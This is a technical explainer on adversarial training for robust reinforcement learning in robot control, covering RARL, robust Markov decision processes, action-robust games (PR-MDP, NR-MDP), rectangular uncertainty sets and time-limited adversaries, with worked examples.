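# Adversarial training of reinforcement learning policies against perturbed actions and dynamics

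## The problem of changed dynamics and the game used to address it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers. Real robots are slow, costly and easy to break, so much of the training takes place in a physics simulator. No simulator matches the real robot exactly. Floor friction, limb mass and outside forces all differ somewhat, so controllers that do well in simulation often fail on the real robot. Adversarial training is one remedy. A second program learns to disturb the controller during training, and the controller has to learn the task despite the disturbance.

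### One robot in one simulator

Walker2D, a common test problem, is a two-dimensional simulated figure with a torso and two legs, made of seven rigid links with motors at six joints. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) tested RARL, a form of adversarial training, on Walker2D and four other problems.

At each time step $t$ the simulator supplies the *state* $s_t$, which for the walker is 17 numbers giving joint angles and velocities. The *policy* $\pi$, usually a neural network, turns the state into an *action* $a_t$, here a torque for each motor. The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The simulator also pays a *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$, which for a walker typically credits forward speed and deducts effort. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the *return*:

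$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a discount factor and a rule for where episodes start.

Ordinary reinforcement learning holds $P$ constant and searches for the policy with the highest return under it, so the policy sometimes overfits to that $P$. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a walker that learns on carpet and then has to cross ice. Pushing back hard with the planted foot moves the torso forward on carpet, but on ice the same torque makes the foot slide. The torso pitches, and within a few steps the joints reach angles and velocities that hardly ever occurred in training.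 The policy has had little training in those states, so a first slip tends to end in a fall. Extra mass degrades performance more gradually, because it makes every torque the policy learned slightly too weak.

Small changes in dynamics matter because they act at every step. If a new floor raises the walker's chance of falling at each step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, its chance of still standing after 500 steps drops from about 61 per cent to under 1 per cent. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns more generally that a policy tuned to estimated dynamics may do poorly even under dynamics close to the estimate.

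### What to maximize when the dynamics may vary

Once $P$ can vary, "the highest return" no longer identifies a single policy, so the designer has to decide how to weigh one environment against another. In a hypothetical case with ten equally likely floors, one of them ice, policy A returns 100 on each of the other nine floors and 20 on ice, while policy B returns 80 and 60, respectively.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
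| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over all ten floors | 92 | 78 |
| Mean over the worst two floors | 60 | 70 |
| Return on the worst floor | 20 | 60 |

*Domain randomization* targets the objective in the top row, without an adversary. The designer sets a range for friction, mass and so on, the simulator draws new values from it at random, and the policy learns to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[R(\pi,P)\right]$. The ranking depends on the probabilities the designer picked. If ice made up more than a third of the floors, B would have the higher mean. Pinto and colleagues object to the mean because it assumes a known distribution over the simulator's parameters. They add that a large fraction of policies trained to maximize it are likely to fail in a different environment.

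The middle row is a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, here one fifth. Pinto and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the return and $Q_\alpha$ the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of returns lie. With a handful of tied returns the formula needs care. Nine of A's ten returns equal 100, so the condition taken literally would let all ten in; the usual reading counts exactly the worst fifth, which means ice and one other floor. The choice of $\alpha$ also decides the contest. At three tenths A and B tie at about 73, and for any larger fraction A comes out ahead.

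The bottom row counts only the worst environment. The *max-min objective* is to choose the policy with the highest return under the worst allowed dynamics, which here is B. This requires a list of possible dynamics but not their probabilities, so the choice depends heavily on what the list includes. If we added an eleventh floor on which every policy scored 0, A and B would have the same worst-case return, and the objective would no longer favor B.

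The formal objective of adversarial training is max-min, but Pinto and colleagues motivate RARL through CVaR. The adversary steers episodes towards the protagonist's worst ones, and the limit on the adversary's force corresponds to $\alpha$, with a stronger adversary matching a smaller $\alpha$. They offer this correspondence as an intuition and do not prove it.

### The robust Markov decision process

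A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics, the *uncertainty set*, and counts the worst member:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) gives the example of a car, for which the set of possible dynamics might cover the range of masses the vehicle could have. If a set built from data contains the true dynamics with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the robust policy's return is no lower than its computed worst case.

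Grand-Clément shows that, for general sets, even deciding whether the worst-case return of one given policy falls below a given number is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a map of points and arrows has a tour that visits each point exactly once. It places a reward at one point and lets the adversary pick the transitions, subject to a balance condition that makes the problem hard by tying all the points together. The adversary can hold the return down to a certain level exactly when such a tour exists.

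A *rectangular* set removes the ties. In the stricter version the adversary picks the transition probabilities for every state and action separately, so that

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

and any combination of the separate picks belongs to the set. In the looser version it picks separately for each state, but jointly for the actions available there. One huge minimization then breaks up into many small ones. Writing $v(s)$ for the best worst-case return from state $s$, the stricter version gives

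$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left(r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\right)$$

A computer can start from any guess for $v$, apply the right-hand side to every state, and repeat. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.9$, 44 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 1 per cent of its starting value. The looser version works too if the set is closed and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member), though the best policy may then need to randomize between actions. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that this kind of state-by-state calculation gives the right answer for every reward, starting point and discount factor only if the set is rectangular, at least after all weighted averages of its members are added.

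Friction does not satisfy the rectangularity condition because the floor has one coefficient, which affects every state in which a foot touches the ground. A rectangular set would let the floor be as slippery as ice in some postures and grip like carpet in others, within the same episode. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes the same tradeoff, in which rectangularity makes the problem tractable but is notorious for producing overly cautious policies, and the problem is NP-hard without it.

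A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much this caution can lower the guaranteed return. An episode lasts one step and starts in either of two states with equal probability. The dynamics depend on a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1. In the first state, the sensible action gives an average reward of $1-p$. In the second, the policy can take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble with an average reward of $2p-1$. If both states share the same $p$, a policy that gambles half the time guarantees an expected return of 1/4, because the effects of $p$ in the two states cancel. A rectangular set lets the adversary set $p$ to 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, which lowers the best guarantee to 0.

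All of this assumes a *tabular* problem, one with few enough states to list. Dividing each of the walker's 17 numbers into just ten bands would give $10^{17}$ states. Tessler and colleagues also note that it is unclear where a set of transition probabilities should come from in practice, and whether the tabular methods extend to neural networks.

### The zero-sum Markov game

The way round these obstacles is to stop computing the minimum and train something to find it. In a *two-player zero-sum Markov game* both players see the state $s_t$ and act at the same time. The protagonist, with policy $\mu$, plays $a_t$; the adversary, with policy $\nu$, plays $a'_t$; and the next state depends on both actions. The protagonist receives the reward $r(s_t,a_t,a'_t)$ and the adversary receives its negative. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training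 with Langevin Dynamics*, state the objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\mu,\nu),\qquad J(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

A pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player gains by changing alone:

$$J(\mu,\nu^*)\ \le\ J(\mu^*,\nu^*)\ \le\ J(\mu^*,\nu)\qquad\text{for all }\mu,\nu$$

In the ten-floor example, the protagonist chooses policy A or B and the adversary chooses the floor. Policy B on ice is an equilibrium in which the protagonist gets 60. If the protagonist switched to A, it would get only 20, and if the adversary switched to any other floor, the protagonist would get 80.

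Many games have no equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice. Suppose that one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 and the adversary decides which. If the protagonist commits to a door and the adversary knows which one, the protagonist gets nothing, but if it chooses by tossing a coin, it gets 1/2 on average. $\max_\mu\min_\nu J$ is never larger than $\min_\nu\max_\mu J$, because whoever moves second can respond to the other. Shapley showed in 1953 that the two are equal in games of this type if the players may randomize, and Tessler and colleagues cite a 1970 extension by Maitra and Parthasarathy to continuous actions. When the players are neural networks, Kamalaruban and colleagues point out, $J$ lacks the curvature in the networks' weights that would guarantee an equilibrium between two particular networks (a *pure* equilibrium), so one may not exist. They look instead for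 a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each player draws its network from a probability distribution.

Pinto and colleagues argue that a second player's pushes can stand in for changes in friction or mass, because errors in the dynamics can be treated as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like forces at the contact points against the direction of motion. For mass, suppose a block on a level, frictionless track is 10 per cent heavier than the simulator's block of mass $m$. It obeys $F=1.1\,m\ddot{x}$, where $F$ is the motor's force and $\ddot{x}$ the acceleration, and this is the same as $m\ddot{x}=F-0.1\,m\ddot{x}$. The heavier block therefore moves exactly as the original would under an opposing force of $0.1\,m\ddot{x}$. That force changes from moment to moment, so a constant push can't reproduce it, but an adversary that reacts to the state might. Pinto and colleagues then hypothesize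 that a policy that withstands every disturbance will also withstand changed test conditions. The algebra shows only that a suitable force exists, and a learned adversary may not find that force or may have limits that rule it out.

The timing also differs, because the adversary in a robust Markov decision process picks the dynamics once, before the episode, while in a Markov game it moves at every step. Grand-Clément shows that this makes no difference to the best policy for discounted return and well-behaved rectangular sets. In other cases the difference can be large, as in the example of the two doors (again adapted from his notes). Suppose the walker passes the doors on every second step, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a maximum possible return of 4.74. If the adversary can change the good door each time, the walker can do no better than toss a coin each time, for a return of 2.37. If the good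 door stays the same for the whole episode, the walker can toss a coin once, see which door was good and use it from then on, for a return of 4.29. Real friction also mostly stays the same throughout an episode, but a policy trained only against an adversary that changes its move at every step gains little from learning to identify the floor it is on.

### Where the idea came from

Control engineers studied worst-case disturbances long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In $H_\infty$ control, they design a controller that limits the harm from any disturbance in proportion to the disturbance's size. Luo (2013), in *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design*, explains that for nonlinear systems this means solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which describes a continuous-time game between control and disturbance. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance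 Attenuation* (2025) lists the drawbacks of $H_\infty$ control as heavy computation and the need for a precise linearized model. Robust control and robust reinforcement learning also have somewhat different goals. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) explains that traditional robust control seeks stability whatever the reward function, while robust reinforcement learning is concerned with the return under similar dynamics and can in principle learn without knowing the true dynamics.

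The game theory dates from Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games, and the usual reference in reinforcement learning is Littman's 1994 work on Markov games. Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on robust Markov decision processes in 1973, according to Grand-Clément, and noticed the resemblance to stochastic games. The subject grew quickly only after 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the papers that authors cite for the max-min problem over an uncertainty set.

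In the same year, Morimoto and Doya published "Robust reinforcement learning" in the journal *Neural Computation*. They took the disturbance from $H_\infty$ control and used a learner to produce it, training that learner against the controller. The learned disturber was more than a decade old when RARL used neural networks for both players and trained them in a physics simulator.

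## Choosing what the adversary may change

The designer first decides what the adversary controls. This choice determines how much access to the simulator training needs, and it limits which differences between the simulator and the real world training can prepare the protagonist for. There are five main options.

| What the adversary does | Access it needs | Real differences it can stand for |
| --- | --- | --- |
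| Replaces the action on some steps | The action signal | Sudden pushes, motor faults, lost commands |
| Adds to the action | The action signal | A steady opposing force, moderate extra mass, weak or noisy motors |
| Pushes on chosen body parts | A simulator that accepts outside forces during an episode | Wind, knocks, some changes in ground contact |
| Changes physical constants | Write access to mass, friction and so on | Errors in those particular constants |
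| Alters the next state within a bound | Control over the simulator's state or its transition probabilities | Any error in the dynamics that stays small at each step |

Replacing an action or adding to it requires no access to the physics. A few lines of code between the protagonist and the simulator can alter the command, and the same code would run on a real robot if falls were acceptable. Tessler and colleagues object that earlier methods, including RARL, require a simulator and control over it. RARL's adversary pushes on body parts, which requires a physics engine that accepts outside forces. Changing physical constants requires write access to them, and changing friction during an episode also requires a simulator that accepts new values without a restart.

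To bound the next state, researchers usually let the adversary pick any probability distribution over next states that is close to the simulator's own. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) mentions two measures of closeness from earlier work. A *Wasserstein* bound limits how far, on average, the adversary may move probability from one state to another. A *chi-square* bound limits how much it may reweight the outcomes that the simulator already produces. The choice matters for robots because a simulator without randomness produces only one next state, which leaves a chi-square adversary nothing to reweight unless the designer adds noise first.

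### What a limited push can imitate

A point mass on a line is enough to show how far an added force reaches. Let the simulated mass be 1, so that its acceleration is

$$\ddot{x}=u+w,\qquad |u|\le 1,\quad |w|\le 0.25$$

where $u$ is the protagonist's force and $w$ the adversary's. A real mass of $m$ would accelerate at $u/m$ under the same command. The adversary imitates it exactly if $u+w=u/m$, which gives

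$$w=u\left(\frac{1}{m}-1\right)$$

At full action ($u=1$), the limit on $w$ allows $1/m$ to lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so the adversary covers masses from 0.8 to 1.33. At smaller actions it covers a wider range, because the force needed for a given mass shrinks with $u$.

| Real mass | Adversary's force at full action | Largest action at which the adversary can imitate this mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
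| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1.33 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.33 |

The adversary can imitate a mass of 0.5 only when the protagonist uses a quarter of its force or less. Light masses are harder to imitate than heavy ones. An adversary as strong as the motor could imitate any mass above 0.5, however heavy, because even the heaviest mass would only require it to cancel the motor's force, but imitating a mass of 0.25 would take three times the motor's force.

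Friction that grows with speed also exceeds the adversary's limit once the mass moves fast enough. If the real mass feels a drag of $-cv$, where $v$ is its velocity, the adversary can reproduce it with $w=-cv$ only while $c|v|\le 0.25$. For $c=0.1$, this holds up to a speed of 2.5, which the mass passes after about 2.9 units of time at full throttle. From then on, the adversary holds it back with a constant 0.25 and its speed keeps climbing, whereas the real mass would level off at a speed of 10. Training therefore covers the drag at the start of a long run but not at higher speeds, and testing the protagonist only on short trips would not reveal the gap.

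An adversary that sets the mass directly has the opposite strengths. Given a range from 0.5 to 2, it covers every mass in that range at every action. But when $u=0$ the acceleration is $0/m$, which is zero for any mass, so this adversary can't move a resting body, and the protagonist learns nothing about wind. An adversary that alters the next state could imitate both wind and a change of mass. With time steps of 0.1, a mass of 0.5 at full action gains 0.2 in speed per step where the simulated mass gains 0.1, so a bound of 0.1 on the adversary's change to the speed is enough. But if the same bound applies to position, the adversary can also shift the mass sideways by 0.1 while its speed stays at zero. No force or change of mass could do this, so the protagonist spends part of its training on physically impossible motion.

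On a robot with several joints, the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. A walker's motors act between its links, so while both feet are off the ground, no combination of joint torques can change the path of its center of mass. A gust of wind can, and an adversary that perturbs only the walker's actions can't reproduce that effect, however strong the adversary is. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue more generally that an adversary confined to the action channel can represent only a restricted class of dynamics, which isn't guaranteed to include the test conditions. They count large changes in joint mass and friction as outside such an adversary's training distribution.

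A disturbance that the adversary can produce may still not appear in training. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an adversary that always applies the same push in a given state will never apply the opposite push there, although the rules allow both. In the point-mass example, an adversary that always imitates a heavy mass gives the protagonist no practice with a light one.

### Taking over the action: the PR-MDP

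Tessler and colleagues defined two games in which the adversary works through the action alone, and they are the best understood of the options in theory. In the *probabilistic action robust* Markov decision process, or PR-MDP, the adversary takes over on a random fraction $\alpha$ of the steps and its action runs in place of the protagonist's. (This $\alpha$ is an adversary budget, unrelated to the $\alpha$ of CVaR.) With $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the robot follows the mixture

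$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\mu(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

and the protagonist maximizes its return under the worst $\nu$. Tessler and colleagues link this game to abrupt forces, such as someone suddenly pushing the robot. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, the suggested causes are actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure, and also patients who refuse a prescribed drug, forget it or take too much.

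In most zero-sum games the best policy may have to randomize, as in the example of the two doors. In a PR-MDP it never does. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The value of the game then satisfies

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_{a}Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_{b}Q(s,b)$$

The maximum and the minimum are in separate terms because the environment executes only one of the two actions. The best $a$ is the same whichever $b$ the adversary picks, so the protagonist gains nothing by randomizing and can take the action with the highest $Q$. The coin toss helped in the two-door example because the reward there depended on both choices together.

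The protagonist still has to allow for the adversary, because $v$ includes all the later takeovers. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in ten steps along a ledge, for a reward of 100, or in ten steps across open ground, for a reward of 80. On the ledge, a single takeover sends it over the edge and the return is 0. On open ground, each takeover costs 2. The expected return is $100(1-\alpha)^{10}$ on the ledge and $80-20\alpha$ on open ground. The ledge is better without an adversary, but at $\alpha=0.1$ it is worth about 35 and the open ground 78. Open ground becomes the better route when $\alpha$ is a little above 2 per cent, so even a small budget can change the whole plan.

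A PR-MDP is also a robust Markov decision process in disguise. From the protagonist's side, an adversary that plays $\nu$ on a fraction $\alpha$ of the steps is the same as a world without an adversary but with different dynamics:

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_{b}\nu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b)$$

The reward changes in the same way. As $\nu$ runs over all the adversary's policies, $P_\nu$ runs over an uncertainty set, and the best policy for the PR-MDP is the best policy for the worst member of that set. The set is convex, and it is rectangular in the looser sense because the adversary chooses its action probabilities separately in each state. The designer gets a tractable uncertainty set by choosing one number, without specifying which masses or frictions it contains.

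But that set contains only what the robot's own actions can produce. At $\alpha=0.1$, an outcome that the intended action never causes can reach a probability of at most 0.1, and only if some other available action would cause it. If the real floor makes the robot slip on three steps out of ten, no member of the set matches it. Liu and colleagues give the corresponding bound for policies. The mixture lies within a *total variation distance* of $\alpha$ from the protagonist's own policy, which means that the probability of any set of actions changes by at most $\alpha$. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge the tradeoff and write that their approach can't handle every kind of worst-case perturbation.

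### What the convergence theorem guarantees

To solve a PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues alternate between the players. With the adversary held fixed, the algorithm computes the protagonist's best response, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It then finds the adversary's most damaging action in each state, looking one step ahead and using the current values for everything later, and mixes this new policy $\nu'$ into the old one:

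$$\nu_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\nu_k+\eta\,\nu'$$

The step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $v_k$ is the value of the $k$-th pair of policies and $v^*$ the value of the game, then

$$\lVert v_k-v^*\rVert_\infty\ \le\ (1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\lVert v_{k-1}-v^*\rVert_\infty$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error over all states. The factor is below 1, so the error shrinks at every round, whatever adversary the algorithm starts from. At $\eta=1$ the factor is $\gamma$, the same as for the sweeps of a rectangular problem. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$ it is 0.99, and bringing the error below 1 per cent of its starting value takes 459 rounds instead of 44. Tessler and colleagues expect smaller steps to cope better with errors in the calculations, but they offer this as a reasonable assumption, without a proof.

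The proof also shows that $v_k$ approaches $v^*$ from above. Before the last round, the protagonist is responding to an adversary that has not yet found its best policy, so it achieves a higher return than it could guarantee. If training stops early, the protagonist's return against its current adversary will therefore overstate its robustness, even in this ideal case.

The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and an exact best response at every round, and neither assumption holds with neural networks. Tessler and colleagues warn that a small change in the adversary may dramatically change the protagonist's best response, and they leave the effect of errors to later work. They also show that the most damaging one-step policy is the one that best aligns with the downhill gradient of the value. Training the adversary by gradient descent is therefore close to the exact method, though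 they call the neural version a heuristic.

That method also needs either the rewards and transition probabilities or a solver that finds best responses without them. Liu and colleagues removed this requirement for problems with few enough states to list. Their algorithm, ARRLC, runs episodes in an undisturbed simulator and plays the adversary's action itself with probability $\alpha$. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of $Q$ for every state and action. The protagonist takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the adversary takes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate, so both players explore. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates bounds how far the current policy falls short of the best one, and the algorithm can report that gap as a certificate.

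With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, ARRLC comes within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than this order even without an adversary, because ordinary reinforcement learning, the case $\alpha=0$, has the same lower bound. Robustness to random takeovers therefore adds almost nothing to the amount of data required. General methods for two-player games pay more, since they don't use the separation between the maximum and the minimum. Liu and colleagues cite one whose requirement is larger by a factor of $A$ and another by a factor of $H^2$. With 10 actions and 20 steps, these factors are 10 and 400. All of this holds only for problems small enough for a table, which leaves out the walker.

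### Adding to the action: the NR-MDP

In the second game from Tessler and colleagues, the *noisy action robust* Markov decision process or NR-MDP, both players act on every step. The protagonist chooses $a$, the adversary chooses $b$, and the robot executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

Tessler and colleagues associate this game with a constant interfering force, and with robots that are heavier or lighter than expected. Because the executed action is a weighted average, it always stays within the motors' limits. However, the averaging also reduces the protagonist's control. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $b=0$, for example, a full command is executed at four fifths of its strength.

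This changes which masses the adversary can imitate. Consider again the unit point mass, with $\alpha=0.2$ and both players' actions between −1 and 1. When the protagonist commands full force, the executed force lies between 0.6 and 1, which corresponds to masses from 1 to 1.67. The adversary can't imitate a lighter mass because that would take more force than the motor has. When the protagonist commands half force, the range widens to masses from 0.83 to 2.5. Vinitsky and colleagues instead use the form $a+\alpha b$, which lets the adversary imitate lighter masses at full force too if the simulator accepts commands beyond the normal limit. If the simulator caps the sum at the motor's maximum, the adversary again can't imitate lighter masses at full force.

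The best policy in an NR-MDP may have to randomize, and Tessler and colleagues prove it with a one-state example. Actions run from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action, so both extremes are good and the middle is worthless. If the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary answers with −1, and the executed action is $1-2\alpha$. For $\alpha$ up to one half, the best that a predictable protagonist can guarantee is

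$$(1-2\alpha)^2$$

If the protagonist instead tosses a coin between −1 and 1, the adversary no longer knows which way to push. The expected reward is

$$(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2$$

because the cross terms cancel, and the adversary's best choice is $b=0$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the guarantee rises from 0.64 to 0.81. A PR-MDP with the same reward and budget gives 0.90, and the protagonist gets it by playing 1 every time, because the adversary can spoil only the steps on which it takes over.

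The example is artificial, but robots face similar situations. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not go straight ahead, so the two extreme actions are good and the middle one is bad. Randomizing doesn't help if the value of an action is concave, meaning that a compromise between two actions does at least as well as the two do on average. The protagonist can then replace the coin toss with the average action and do no worse against any $b$. So the problem arises only in some states, and a designer can often guess which.

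The coin toss also works only if the adversary moves without seeing the result. If it saw $a$ before choosing $b$, it would push against whichever side came up, and the guarantee would fall back to 0.64. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the same distinction with a shop that orders stock. An adversary that knows only the stock in hand must set demand without regard to the order, while one that can choose separately for every action can make demand low when the order is large and high when it is small, which real customers don't do. This corresponds to the difference between the looser and stricter versions of rectangularity. In a PR-MDP, it makes no difference whether the adversary sees the action, because the two actions never combine.

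The NR-MDP has its own convergence result, in which each round reduces the error by a factor of $\gamma$. Each round takes more computation, though, because the adversary's update requires solving a small max-min game over randomized choices in every state, where the PR-MDP requires only a search for the lowest $Q$. The link between the most damaging policy and the gradient also doesn't hold for the NR-MDP. When Tessler and colleagues train neural networks on the NR-MDP, they therefore use the PR-MDP's update with policies that don't randomize, and they concede that this can miss the best policy. The NR-MDP resembles a steady physical error, but the training method is proven only for the PR-MDP.

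### How often the disturbance may change

Whatever the adversary controls, the designer also has to decide how often it may change its mind. Let $\psi_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, for example the mass and friction at that moment. Between a $\psi$ fixed for the whole episode, as in a robust Markov decision process, and one chosen afresh at every step, as in a Markov game, Zouitine and colleagues propose a compromise that limits the change per step:

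$$\lVert\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\rVert\le L$$

A parcel that a robot carries across a warehouse is a fixed disturbance, while a gust of wind can change from one moment to the next. Zouitine and colleagues give two other examples of conditions that change over time, a pendulum whose rod slowly loses mass or stretches with wear and traffic in a busy town.

An adversary with too much freedom can make the protagonist needlessly cautious, as the point mass shows. Suppose the body starts at rest and has to stop at a wall as quickly as possible. If its mass is unknown but fixed, the best plan is to push at full force to the halfway point and then brake at full force. This works for every mass, because a heavier body speeds up and slows down more slowly by the same factor. Now suppose the adversary can vary the mass between 0.8 and 1.33 during the trip. It makes the body light while the protagonist accelerates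 and heavy while it brakes, so a protagonist that waits until halfway to brake hits the wall. To be safe, the protagonist has to brake early enough to stop the heaviest mass from whatever speed it has reached, which in the worst case means braking after 37.5 per cent of the distance. If the true mass is a constant 1, the trip then takes 8 per cent longer. No real parcel changes mass like this, so the extra time gives no protection against the real uncertainty.

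The general reason, according to Grand-Clément, is that any uncertainty set becomes equivalent to its rectangular counterpart if the adversary sees the current state and may choose freely from the set at every step. Only the dynamics of the current state matter at a given step, so an adversary that can pick a new friction at each step can in effect assign a friction to each posture. The objection to rectangular sets then applies even if the designer gave the floor a single friction coefficient.

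Hiding the current state from the adversary doesn't always help the protagonist. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the protagonist earns 1 each time the state stays the same, and there are only two states. The adversary can send everything to one state, send everything to the other, or mix the two. At $\gamma=0.9$, an adversary that must keep one choice can hold the return to about 4.99 out of a possible 10. An adversary that may alternate can change the state at every step and hold the return to 0. It needs only a clock and the starting state to do this.

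A limit on the change per step rules out such tricks while still allowing slow drift. Zouitine and colleagues turn it into a standard game by treating $\psi$ as part of the state, so that the adversary's move is a small step $b$ with $\lVert b\rVert\le L$. If the protagonist can observe $\psi$, repeated calculation of the values converges, as in the rectangular case. On a real robot it usually can't observe $\psi$, and then the guarantee is much weaker. Zouitine and colleagues prove only that the worst-case return changes by at most $L'$ per step of drift, where

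$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r$$

Here $L_P$ and $L_r$ limit the change per step in the transition probabilities and the rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 that don't drift, and $L_P=0.001$, the value of $L'$ is 9.9. Returns can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative after eleven steps.

The evidence that the limit helps is therefore mostly experimental. Zouitine and colleagues trained policies for five simulated robots with three uncertain constants each, scaled each constant's range to run from 0 to 1, and set $L=0.001$, so that a constant needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They compared the results with M2TD3, an existing method that, on their account, lets the adversary choose the constants afresh at every step. On their scale, ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The version of M2TD3 with the limit, whose protagonist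 did not observe the constants, had these averages over the five robots:

| Test | Limited change per step | Free change (M2TD3) | Domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary with limited change | 2.90 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| Fixed constants, average over 1,000 combinations | 2.91 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Fixed constants, worst combination | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The test in the top row favors the limited version, which trained under the same conditions. The tests with fixed constants are more informative. If letting the adversary change the constants freely gave extra protection, M2TD3 should have done better on the worst combination. On average it did not, and it did much worse over the whole range. Some of the gains are exaggerated because the scores are divided by M2TD3's lead over ordinary training, which makes every other score look large when that lead is small. The average in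 the bottom row also combines mixed results. The limited version was ahead on four of the robots, though often by margins that were small compared with the variation between training runs. On the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant, it scored −0.06 on the worst combination, no better than ordinary training, and the adversary with free change produced the more robust policy.

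## Running the training loop with one adversary

Once the designer has chosen what the adversary may change, the two policies must learn together. Nobody can compute an exact best response for a neural network, so practical methods alternate between a few gradient steps for one player and a few for the other. Pinto and colleagues did this in RARL, where the adversary pushes on the robot's body. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues did it with perturbed actions, in a method that learns from stored experience.

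### One round of RARL

RARL starts both policies from random weights and then alternates between training each one. It first trains the protagonist while keeping the adversary's weights frozen, though the adversary still chooses its actions based on the state. It then freezes the protagonist's weights and trains the adversary.

```
start with random weights for protagonist and adversary
repeat N_iter times:
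    repeat N_mu times:                 (adversary frozen)
        run N_traj episodes with both policies acting
        keep state, protagonist's action and r at each step
        update the protagonist to raise its return
    repeat N_nu times:                 (protagonist frozen)
        run N_traj new episodes with both policies acting
        keep state, adversary's action and -r at each step
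        update the adversary to raise its return
return both policies
```

Each update uses only one player's actions. For the protagonist, the adversary's pushes are part of the environment, like gusts of wind, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can perform the update. RARL uses *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) alternates updates in the same way but uses PPO, a simpler algorithm of the same family.

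TRPO trains only on episodes from the current policies, so the loop discards each batch after one update. If $N_\mu=N_\nu$, half of the simulated episodes train only the adversary.

The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, so the behavior it learns depends on whether the task's rewards are mostly positive or negative. Suppose a walker receives a reward of 3 per step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the adversary's total is −3,000 if the walker survives to the end and −600 if the adversary topples it after 200 steps, so the adversary learns to end episodes early. If the rewards are mostly negative, such as a penalty for effort at every step, the protagonist gains by falling at once and the adversary gains by keeping it upright. RARL does not penalize the adversary for using force, so only a hard limit keeps its pushes small.

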